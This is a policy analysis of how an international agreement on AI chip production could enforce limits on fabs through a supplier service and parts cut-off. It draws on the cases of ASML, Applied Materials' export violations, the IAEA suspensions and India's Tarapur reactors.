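ASML could cope with losing Chinese orders more easily now than in 2024. The Vanguard USA reports that the company expects sales of €44 billion to €45 billion in 2026, with about 20 per cent from China, and that some customers are already interested in orders for 2029 and 2030. ASML could probably sell many of the machines meant for China to other customers, though perhaps not the older types. Sales to China would still be about €9 billion a year, so ASML has good reason to lobby against losing them.

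### The Dutch government and the Act's supporters

The Dutch government has opposed the MATCH Act, a US attempt to decide whom ASML may serve. In June 2026, trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma went to Washington to lobby the US commerce secretary and members of Congress against it. He said the Netherlands wanted to keep sensitive technology out of places where it could harm Dutch security, but that this "must happen on a voluntary basis", according to The Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*.

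In August, TrendForce relayed a Dutch report that Washington was preparing to push for a near-total ban on ASML's equipment sales to China. By mid-November the Dutch government had formally rejected the Act, and its foreign ministry called the bill's reach into other countries "unacceptable". Zhang reports that the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, spoke in Beijing about his efforts to stop it. A Chinese fab operator that heard this would have reason to doubt that the Dutch would willingly cut it off.

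Other Europeans have taken the Dutch side. Bart Groothuis and Bernd Lange, a Dutch and a German member of the European Parliament, argue that selective enforcement by Washington could damage Europe's trust in the United States, IO+ reports. They have a point, because the United States has made exceptions for its own companies. It let Nvidia keep selling advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. If the United States made similar exceptions under an agreement on chip production, its partners would wonder why ASML should bear the cost of enforcement.

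The Dutch objection to coercion would largely disappear if the Netherlands had joined an agreement and accepted the penalty in advance, but the economic objection would remain. The Netherlands barred EUV exports to China under heavy American pressure, and doing so gave up only future sales. A service cut-off would put existing income at risk.

Supporters of the Act reply that ASML will lose the Chinese market anyway. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, told a Dutch newspaper that Beijing would use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out, according to IO+. FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group, calls DUV lithography the most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain. Chinese chipmakers spent more than $13 billion on DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and Huawei's AI chips depend on such machines.

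If Moolenaar is right, a cut-off costs ASML less than its current sales suggest, because some of those sales will disappear within a decade or so anyway. But the prospect of losing them may also encourage ASML to sell as much as it can before then. Dassen draws the opposite conclusion from China's progress. In October 2026 he said limiting immersion technology might slow China down but wouldn't stop it from building its own equipment.

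Supporters also want to reduce officials' freedom to make exceptions. Under the existing American blacklist, officials assess a company's subsidiaries one at a time and can approve licences. The original bill, according to Tom's Hardware, would have written the restrictions into law so that they covered new subsidiaries automatically. This would have made the penalty more predictable. Negotiators have since softened the bill's terms on service, which suggests that it is hard to get governments to commit in advance to an expensive penalty.

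### How China could reply

China can make a cut-off more damaging for the suppliers and their governments. According to IO+, China adopted decrees in 2026 that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. ASML might then have to break either Chinese law or the law of the country that ordered the cut-off. ASML warns investors about this kind of conflict in its annual report.

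The decrees may matter more for service than for sales, because a toolmaker has usually signed a contract to service a fab but may not yet have signed one for a new machine it refuses to sell. ASML also has staff and a repair centre in China that the Chinese government could penalise.

China's other main way to retaliate is to restrict exports of critical minerals. It already does this for some minerals, and IO+ reports that observers expect further limits on exports to the United States and Europe if the MATCH Act passes. Such limits could hurt carmakers and defence companies that have nothing to do with chips, which would then press their governments to back down. A supplier government might accept an €80 million loss at ASML but still refuse to risk a shortage of magnets.

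China's response would probably depend on who was behind the overrun. If the Chinese government had ordered it, China would likely retaliate, and suppliers should expect that before they make the threat. If China had signed the agreement and a company had cheated without Beijing's approval, Beijing might prefer to stop the company itself. If the fab were in Taiwan or South Korea, China would have little reason to protect it and might join other countries in demanding a penalty.

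### Why TSMC is harder to threaten

ASML's largest customer, which it doesn't name, is almost certainly TSMC. That customer bought €7.8 billion worth of machines and services in 2025, nearly as much as ASML sold in all of Taiwan. It is unlikely to be Samsung, because ASML's sales to South Korea were only slightly larger and SK Hynix accounts for a substantial part of them. A dispute with TSMC could therefore put almost a quarter of ASML's sales at risk.

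A fab the size of Jinhua's is a minor customer, and few people outside its country would notice if it closed. But cutting off TSMC's main AI chip plant would leave the countries that did it short of chips, and American technology companies would be among the first to complain. TSMC's managers know this and might reasonably expect suppliers to settle for a fine.

TSMC might be easier to deter because it has a large legal business to lose, while an overrun of 5 per cent would add little to its profits. A cut-off might also send customers to Samsung or Intel, at least for the chips those companies can make. TSMC would probably keep to its limit even if it thought a cut-off quite unlikely. Deterrence would be harder if Taiwan's government, or someone who had taken control of the plant, wanted the chips badly enough to accept the loss.

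ASML is also less likely than Applied Materials to lose customers to rivals by withdrawing service, because no other company sells EUV machines. A fab that lost Applied Materials' support might switch permanently to a competitor's machines, whereas ASML would probably get its EUV customer back when the penalty ended.

Suppliers could make the threat against TSMC more believable by choosing a smaller penalty. Slowing a plant's scanners for a year would leave most customers with most of their chips. But suppliers would have to impose a smaller penalty more reliably. If the penalty costs TSMC only twice what it gains from an overrun, and inspectors catch half of all overruns, suppliers would have to impose it in every detected case just to cancel out the gain. If inspectors catch nine in ten, imposing it in 56 per cent of detected cases is enough. A mild penalty therefore depends on good inspections,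 which should be easier to arrange at a plant as well known as TSMC's than at one whose government obstructs the inspectors.

### Supplies that get through anyway

Even if governments order a cut-off, companies may find ways to keep supplying the fab. The best-documented case is in the *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026), issued by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. The order covers 56 violations between November 2020 and July 2022, in which Applied Materials sent, or tried to send, parts of ion implanters worth $126 million to SMIC without a licence.

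Applied Materials had built these machines in Massachusetts and exported them directly to China. In spring 2020, expecting restrictions, it began planning to build only part of each machine in Massachusetts and send it, with the remaining components, to a subsidiary in South Korea. The subsidiary would finish and test the machine, then ship it to SMIC. On 25 September 2020 the bureau told Applied Materials that it needed a licence for such exports. The next day a manager told staff to go into "hyper drive" on the Korean plan, and the first machine left South Korea in March 2021.

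The company had a strong motive. It expected to lose $112 million to $150 million a year in sales if it couldn't deliver implanters to SMIC, and more than $1 billion a year if it lost all of SMIC's business. It had applied for licences but feared that SMIC would switch to foreign rivals while it waited. One manager wrote that competitors were "knocking on their door" and promising immediate delivery.

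Applied Materials has admitted the conduct, but according to the order, it misunderstood the law. Its trade staff believed that doing enough work on the machines in South Korea would make them foreign products outside American control. That test comes from customs law and doesn't apply to export controls. The case is a bad sign for an agreement that relies on suppliers, because Applied Materials had a compliance department and long experience with licences, and it still settled on a reading of the rules that let it keep a valuable customer.

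The bureau fined the company $252.5 million, exactly twice the value of the equipment. It also imposed a three-year export ban but suspended it, so that the ban would take effect only if the company failed to pay or to complete two audits. A supplier that feared such a ban would have a strong reason to obey. The fine alone might not be enough, since it was about 1 per cent of the company's 2022 revenue and came more than three years after the last violation. By then, a fab exceeding its production limit could have made all the extra chips it wanted.

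Applied Materials' engineers had left Jinhua on the day of Jinhua's ban in 2018. SMIC was a far more valuable customer, and bought 180 of Applied's machines for about $1.4 billion between 2016 and 2020. Given the money involved, one would expect suppliers to comply more readily when the customer is small. These two cases fit that pattern but can't prove it, and Applied thought its route to SMIC through Korea was legal.

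Suppliers also had legal ways around the export controls. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Lam Research could not export a certain etching chamber to China from its American factories, but could sell the same chamber from Malaysia to an advanced Chinese fab if no Americans took part. Applied Materials and KLA used factories in Singapore in a similar way. A cut-off would have to cover a supplier's foreign subsidiaries from the start, or the supplier could ship from those subsidiaries instead.

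Neighbouring fabs could also help a penalised fab keep running. Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC buildings joined by an automated track that carries wafers between them. American rules restricted one building but let the other import machines for older chips. If suppliers cut off only the first building, the operator could send wafers next door for any step that building's machines could no longer do. Inspectors would need to treat such buildings as a single fab.

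Applied Materials' violations concerned new machines, so they are only indirect evidence of whether suppliers would withhold service and parts. Engineers' visits would be harder to hide from inspectors than a shipment from South Korea, but many spare parts are smaller than an ion implanter and easier to smuggle. Suppliers outside the agreement could also weaken the penalty. If Japan refused to join, Tokyo Electron could take over customers that Lam and Applied Materials had to abandon, and the American companies would then press their government to end the penalty.

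### Does using the penalty weaken it?

If suppliers cut off one fab, the others would see that they could be next and might start to hoard parts. Chinese chipmakers seem to have reacted this way to export controls. According to Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026), China's share of ASML's revenue rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 per cent in the third, just before the United States tightened its rules that October. ASML was also working through a backlog of old orders, so fear of the new rules explains only part of the rise. Patel and colleagues also say that toolmakers' sales to China soared because buyers expected loopholes to close.

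In the model, a fab can weaken the penalty by hoarding spares. If a fab that cannibalises its scanners has 40 spares instead of 20, its decline starts six months later and its two-year loss falls from 7.4 to 3.5 times the overrun. If inspectors catch half of all overruns, suppliers would then have to impose the penalty in 57 per cent of detected cases to deter overruns, up from 27 per cent. A fab with 80 spares would lose nothing in two years, so the penalty would not deter it over that period even if suppliers were certain to impose it.

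But a cut-off also shows that the suppliers are willing to carry out their threat. Suppose other operators raise their estimate of the chance of a penalty from one in four to three in four after seeing one. Their expected loss would rise from 0.9 to 1.3 times the gain, even though they had doubled their spares. In this example, the penalty deters more after its first use. It would deter less if operators had already believed the threat, because they would learn little from seeing a cut-off but would still buy the extra parts.

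Suppliers can't avoid this problem by keeping the penalty in reserve, since fear of restrictions was enough to make YMTC prepare for them. If inspectors caught a fab breaking the limits and it went unpunished, other operators would conclude that the threat was empty. The case for imposing the penalty after a proven overrun is therefore fairly strong, at least against a fab that the supplier countries can do without.

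Fabs can hoard only what suppliers will sell them. ASML would notice if a customer suddenly ordered twice its usual number of parts, but it would also profit from the order, so an agreement couldn't leave the decision about whether to fill it to ASML alone. Repeated cut-offs might do more lasting harm by leading fabs to depend less on ASML. The company already warns in its annual report that customers may do more of their own servicing or hire other firms.

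This is a much bigger weakness for DUV than for EUV. Even if droplet generators now last three times as long as in 2019, an EUV fab with 20 scanners would need more than 160 of them to run for two years, and ASML would almost certainly notice an order that large.

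## How could an agreement on chip production provide for a cut-off?

An agreement on chip production could include a service cut-off as a penalty, so that the suppliers' governments accept it before anyone breaks a limit. None of the main published proposals fully does this. They mostly restrict sales of new machines, and where they cover parts, materials or support, they don't specify how a cut-off would start and end.

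### What the published proposals cover

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would control chip manufacturing equipment, which it defines to include lithography, deposition, etching, measurement, testing and packaging tools, with a fuller list left to an annex. That definition doesn't mention spare parts, materials or servicing, although another article would have a technical body monitor the key inputs to chip production. One member could sell equipment to another only if the treaty's Executive Council agreed by consensus, after considering the risk that the buyer would divert the equipment or leave the agreement. Sales to non-members would face a presumption of denial.

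These rules cover who gets a machine but not what happens to a member that misuses one. If a member broke the agreement, the Council could require more monitoring, make the member give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend direct action against the member's AI development. The sanctions could presumably include a service cut-off, but the draft doesn't mention one.

Simply adding spare parts to the definition of equipment would require the Council's two initial members, the United States and China, to both approve every delivery. A large EUV plant may need some parts almost daily, so either government could withhold approval and stop a plant that had broken no rule.

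*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a cut-off. It proposes a "pause button" for AI, meaning controls that would stop developers from training systems with more than a certain amount of computing power. An international register would cover EUV scanners, lasers, optics, masks, photoresists, process gases and the quartz parts of process chambers. If inspectors found undeclared transfers or inventories that didn't match, the offender could lose future access to everything on the register. A chipmaker that exceeded its production quota could be blacklisted from buying critical inputs such as lithography tools and design software.

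In a passage on tracking finished chips, they also suggest "denying upstream support from vendors" to violators. That could mean field service, but the passage doesn't specify what support the vendors would withdraw, who would order the withdrawal or when support would resume.

The other two proposals would restrict who can obtain or make advanced chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would withhold advanced AI chips, and the most advanced equipment for making them, from any state that an international agency had not found compliant with its safety rules. Members could reassess a state that came into compliance. Barnett and colleagues would restrict equipment such as EUV scanners and materials such as silicon wafers, to prevent certain actors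 from making advanced chips at all.

| Proposal | New machines | Parts | Materials | Servicing | Who loses access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Yes | Not named | Monitored as key inputs | Not named | Outsiders by default, members case by case |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, as vendor support | Those who break the rules |
| Belfield | Only the most advanced | Not named | Not named | Not named | States not found compliant |
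| Barnett and colleagues | Yes | Not named | Yes | Not named | Actors that governments want to keep from making chips |

Belfield argues that withholding chips would work because they are hard to stockpile, since a buyer who stops getting new generations soon falls behind. This argument doesn't apply to spare parts, because a part for a scanner the fab already owns stays useful as long as the scanner does.

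Other proposals go less far. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found export controls on fab equipment in only two, those by Scher and colleagues and by Al Ramiah and colleagues. Koopmanschap and Barten's list of policies has no category for parts, materials or servicing.

### The Atomic Energy Agency's power to suspend assistance

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants to check that states aren't diverting material to weapons, has had a comparable power since 1957. Under Article XII.C of its Statute, inspectors report a breach to the director general, who passes the report to the 35-state Board of Governors. The Board tells the state to remedy the breach. If the state doesn't do so within a reasonable time, the Board may suspend assistance from the agency or its members and call for the return of materials and equipment they supplied.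 The Board can decide this by a simple majority, so no state has a veto.

The Board used the power against North Korea in June 1994, after the country had removed fuel from a reactor in a way that kept inspectors from working out how much plutonium it had made. The Board suspended all assistance except medical projects, and three days later North Korea announced it was leaving the agency. It froze its reactor that October, but in exchange for a US promise of fuel oil and two new reactors. In 2007 the Board suspended about 20 of the agency's roughly 55 projects in Iran, as the UN Security Council had required, but Iran went on enriching uranium.

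The suspensions don't seem to have changed either country's conduct. The IAEA's projects were small, and neither weapons programme depended on them. The Board appears never to have recalled materials. A chip fab depends far more on ASML than North Korea did on the IAEA, so these cases are weak evidence of how much a service cut-off would hurt a fab. But the procedure worked, because a majority could act within days against a state that objected.

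### Tarapur

India's Tarapur reactors are a closer comparison, because they needed regular deliveries from one supplier. General Electric built the two reactors near Bombay in the 1960s. In a 1963 agreement, the United States agreed to supply their enriched uranium for 30 years, and India agreed to use no other fuel in them.

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device. The plutonium came from another reactor, supplied by Canada, which suspended its nuclear cooperation within days. The United States kept sending fuel to Tarapur, with delays. In 1978 Congress passed a law that barred exports to countries that didn't open all their nuclear plants to inspection, which India refused to do. President Carter still approved about 38 tonnes of fuel in 1980, and the Senate let it through by 48 votes to 46. The United States stopped supplying fuel only in 1982, eight years after the test, and agreed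 that France would take over. China and Russia supplied fuel later.

The reactors kept running. India didn't open all its plants to inspection, and it tested nuclear weapons again in 1998. Canada's much faster withdrawal didn't change Indian policy either. Indian engineers finished a half-built Canadian reactor on their own, years late, and India later built more than a dozen reactors based on the Canadian design.

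India also put pressure on the United States by arguing that if the Americans broke the supply agreement, India would no longer have to accept inspections at Tarapur or ask permission to extract plutonium from the used fuel. This was a large part of why the United States helped find another supplier. In 1983 the American secretary of state, George Shultz, even offered spare parts for Tarapur if India couldn't get them elsewhere.

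Tarapur is only a partial test of a cut-off, because the United States never left the reactors without fuel for long. But it shows that a supplier can hesitate for years when the original agreement doesn't include the penalty. The 1963 agreement contained no limit on nuclear testing and no procedure for stopping supply, so every shipment became a new political dispute.

### Who would decide, and on what proof?

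No published proposal contains a complete clause, so the terms below are inferences from these cases and from how fabs depend on their suppliers.

The clause has to name a body that decides whether a fab has exceeded its limit. In the draft treaty this would be the Executive Council, but the Council acts by consensus, so China and the United States could each block a cut-off of their own fabs. The Netherlands and Japan would have no seat at first, although their governments would have to stop ASML and Tokyo Electron from supplying and servicing an offending fab. The draft allows the Council to admit states with specific leverage over AI development, but under consensus each new member would also have a veto.

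Scher and colleagues modelled their Council on the IAEA's Board but didn't copy its majority voting. A majority should probably be enough to approve a cut-off, with the accused state excluded from the vote. The United States and China may refuse to accept this rule for fabs on their own territory, but it could still cover the fabs in Taiwan and South Korea, which make most of today's AI chips. Taiwan would need a special arrangement, because most countries don't recognise it as a state. The draft treaty cites as a precedent an agreement with the United States and the IAEA under which the agency inspects Taiwan's nuclear plants.

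The standard of proof should depend on how much the decision would harm an innocent fab. The draft treaty lets members act against dangerous AI development on "credible evidence". That standard is too weak for a full cut-off, which could ruin a year's production. If inspectors can count wafers to within 2 per cent, a count of 11,000 against a limit of 10,000 would prove a breach, but a count of 10,150 could be a measurement error.

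A weaker standard would be enough for a short pause in deliveries. The draft already lets the head of its technical body make urgent changes to some limits at once, with Council approval needed only after thirty days. The same power would suit pauses in deliveries of parts and materials. If a fab normally held a little over a month's stock, an innocent fab would lose no output during a thirty-day pause, provided suppliers refilled its stock promptly afterwards. A guilty fab would have used up most of its stock by the time the inspectors finished. The engineers should stay during the pause, because a fab can't stockpile their work.

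### A cut-off that starts by default

Once the body has found an overrun, the cut-off should start without a new decision in each supplier country. Otherwise one reluctant government could weaken the penalty, and each government will face pressure from its own industry to delay.

The governments could remove this step by writing the penalty into export licences in advance. ASML would hold a Dutch licence to service a fab and send it parts, and the licence would lapse as soon as the deciding body announced its finding. The Dutch government would then have to act only if it wanted the service to continue. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a related arrangement, in which members share a list of restricted countries and exporters in effect need a licence from an international authority. It also warns that such agreements are hard to protect against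 a country that later decides to break them. A lapsing licence has the same weakness, because the Netherlands could issue a new one, though it would have to do so openly.

The UN Security Council set up a default of this kind in 2015, when it lifted sanctions on Iran under a nuclear deal. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later over the objections of Russia and China, which refused to recognise them. A default can stop a veto from blocking a penalty, but it can't make an unwilling supplier enforce it. The clause would therefore work best if the few countries with irreplaceable suppliers all wanted it.

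Speed also matters before the finding. The draft treaty gives an accused member five days to explain itself. In the running example, the fab makes about 8,300 extra chips in that time, which is tolerable. A six-month debate in the Council after that would be much less tolerable.

### Limits on parts and materials

A fab with a large stock can ignore a cut-off for as long as the stock lasts, so the clause needs to limit the stock fabs can hold. In the model of spares and failures, reducing the stock from six months' supply to one month's raises the fab's first-year loss from 18 to about 50 per cent, or from 5 to about 15 per cent if the fab can strip its own scanners for parts.

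It would be better to set a limit for each important type of part, measured in weeks of normal use, than to limit the total number of parts, because a fab uses up some types much faster than others. The register would only have to cover the scanner components that wear out within a few years or whose failure stops the machine, not all 100,000.

Retired and unused scanners should count as stock, because a fab can take parts from them. The draft treaty similarly counts broken AI chips as working ones until officials certify their destruction, and it bans salvage without permission. Suppliers could also deliver a new part only when the fab hands back the worn one, which would leave the fab with fewer old parts to refurbish. ASML already reuses most of the parts that customers return, so this would mostly formalise what it does.

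The limit would have little effect at first on fabs that have already hoarded spares. A fab with 80 spares that uses 40 a year would take almost two years to get down to a month's supply, even if it bought no more. The agreement could shorten this by having suppliers buy back the surplus.

All of this requires a register of what each fab holds. The draft treaty would have members update a register of AI chips every 90 days, which is too slow for parts if the limit is a month's supply. Suppliers could report each delivery when they make it, and inspectors could check the storeroom against the records. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest barcodes or radio tags for tracking physical parts.

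The register would also help inspectors detect overruns. They could question a fab that uses more photoresist than it needs for its permitted AI chips and its other products. An operator could hide an overrun by making fewer other chips, such as phone processors, so normal photoresist use would not prove that the fab had complied.

Chipmakers would have good reason to object to the register, because their use of parts and materials reveals a lot about their output and process. Under the draft treaty, the technical body would pass everything it learned to the United States and China. China would then know how long TSMC's plants could run without deliveries, including during a blockade of Taiwan. Taiwan would be unlikely to accept that. An inspection body that reported only whether a fab was within its stock limit would reveal much less.

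### Ordinary supply disruptions

Stock limits make a cut-off take effect sooner, but they also make compliant fabs more vulnerable to supply disruptions. In 2011 an earthquake in Japan stopped two plants that made about a quarter of the world's silicon wafers. When Japan tightened its export controls in 2019, South Korean firms waited eight weeks for the first approved shipment of hydrogen fluoride. A fab with one month's supply could have had to stop production in either case, even if it had complied with the agreement.

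If all the stock is in the fab, every additional month of supplies protects a compliant fab for another month, but also gives a cheating fab time to make another 50,000 extra chips. An agreement could ease this conflict by keeping most of the reserve outside the country, where the deciding body controls it. The table uses the running example and assumes that the fab doesn't ration its supplies.

| Stock in the fab | Reserve abroad | Longest disruption a compliant fab can survive | Extra chips before a cheating fab runs short |
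|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | None | 6 months | 300,000 |
| 3 months | None | 3 months | 150,000 |
| 1 month | None | 1 month | 50,000 |
| 1 month | 5 months | 6 months, if deliveries get through | 50,000 |

The IAEA already keeps such a reserve for nuclear fuel. It owns about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, stored in Kazakhstan, which is roughly enough to fill one large reactor. A member country can buy from the reserve if its normal supply fails for reasons other than a commercial dispute, as long as the agency has found no diversion of nuclear material in that country. A reserve of scanner parts and materials could use the same test, but it would have to replace its photoresist every few months, and some resists are specific to one fab.

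A reserve abroad doesn't help if nothing can reach the fab. Taiwan might fear a blockade, or an earthquake that closed its ports, more than a failure at a Japanese chemical plant. It would then want the reserve on the island, where a government that supported exceeding the production limit could seize it. There may be no limit on local stock that satisfies both Taiwan and the countries relying on the penalty. A compromise that let the fab hold two or three months' supply would make the cut-off somewhat slower to take effect.

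India and the United States had the same disagreement in 2006, when they negotiated a new nuclear deal. With Tarapur in mind, India wanted a fuel reserve that would protect its reactors for their whole lifetime, which would have made another cut-off harmless. The American government promised to support one, but Congress then passed a law stating that any reserve should match reasonable operating needs.

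### Protecting the suppliers

The agreement should protect suppliers from being sued for obeying a cut-off. A fab that lost its service could sue ASML for breach of contract, and if several toolmakers withdrew together, it might accuse them of an illegal boycott under competition law. Members could agree to pass laws that block both kinds of claim when a supplier is obeying a cut-off. The Security Council did something similar in 1991, when it told states to make sure that Iraq couldn't claim damages over contracts disrupted by the sanctions.

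Such laws protect a supplier only in the courts of countries that pass them, and ASML would still have staff and property in the fab's country. If that country is a member, the clause should require it to suspend any law that punishes foreign companies for complying, such as China's decrees of 2026.

Compensating suppliers for lost business would reduce the pressure on their governments not to impose a cut-off. Servicing a fab with 20 immersion scanners earns ASML roughly €80 million a year, which is small compared with the cost of an unenforced agreement. The Council's members fund its budget under the draft treaty, and they could fund the compensation too. The fund would probably cover only lost service and supplies, because compensation for new machines that the fab's owner no longer orders would be far more expensive and much harder to calculate. It would therefore do little about the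 larger losses that worry ASML. A supplier that secretly kept serving the fab should have to repay the compensation and face a penalty.

### Restoring service

The clause should state in advance what the fab must do to get its service back. Otherwise the operator has little reason to comply, and the suppliers' governments may keep adding demands. The draft treaty's rules for direct action against AI development are a usable model. They require a state taking such action to publish the conditions for ending it, and to stop when the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ceased. For an overrun, the conditions could be a return to the limit, surrender of the extra chips and a full count of the fab's stocks. Once inspectors confirmed that these had been met, the suppliers' licences would revive automatically, by the same mechanism that made them lapse.

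During a cut-off, the clause should still allow work that prevents accidents, because fabs use toxic and flammable gases. The IAEA similarly kept its medical projects in North Korea going. The operator would have to accept inspectors during this work, because it could otherwise pass off ordinary repairs as safety work.

Inspections also have to continue during a cut-off. Otherwise, the operator could increase its overrun while its stocks lasted, and nobody would be able to count the chips. The agreement should therefore make the duty to accept inspectors independent of the suppliers' duty to provide service, so that an operator can't argue, as India did over Tarapur, that losing supply would release it from inspection.

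A government might respond to a cut-off by leaving the agreement, as North Korea left the IAEA. The draft treaty requires a departing state to give twelve months' notice and to surrender or permanently disable its advanced chipmaking equipment before it leaves. A state that left to keep producing chips would probably refuse to do either with its equipment. The clause should keep the cut-off in force after withdrawal, so that leaving doesn't restore the supply of parts.
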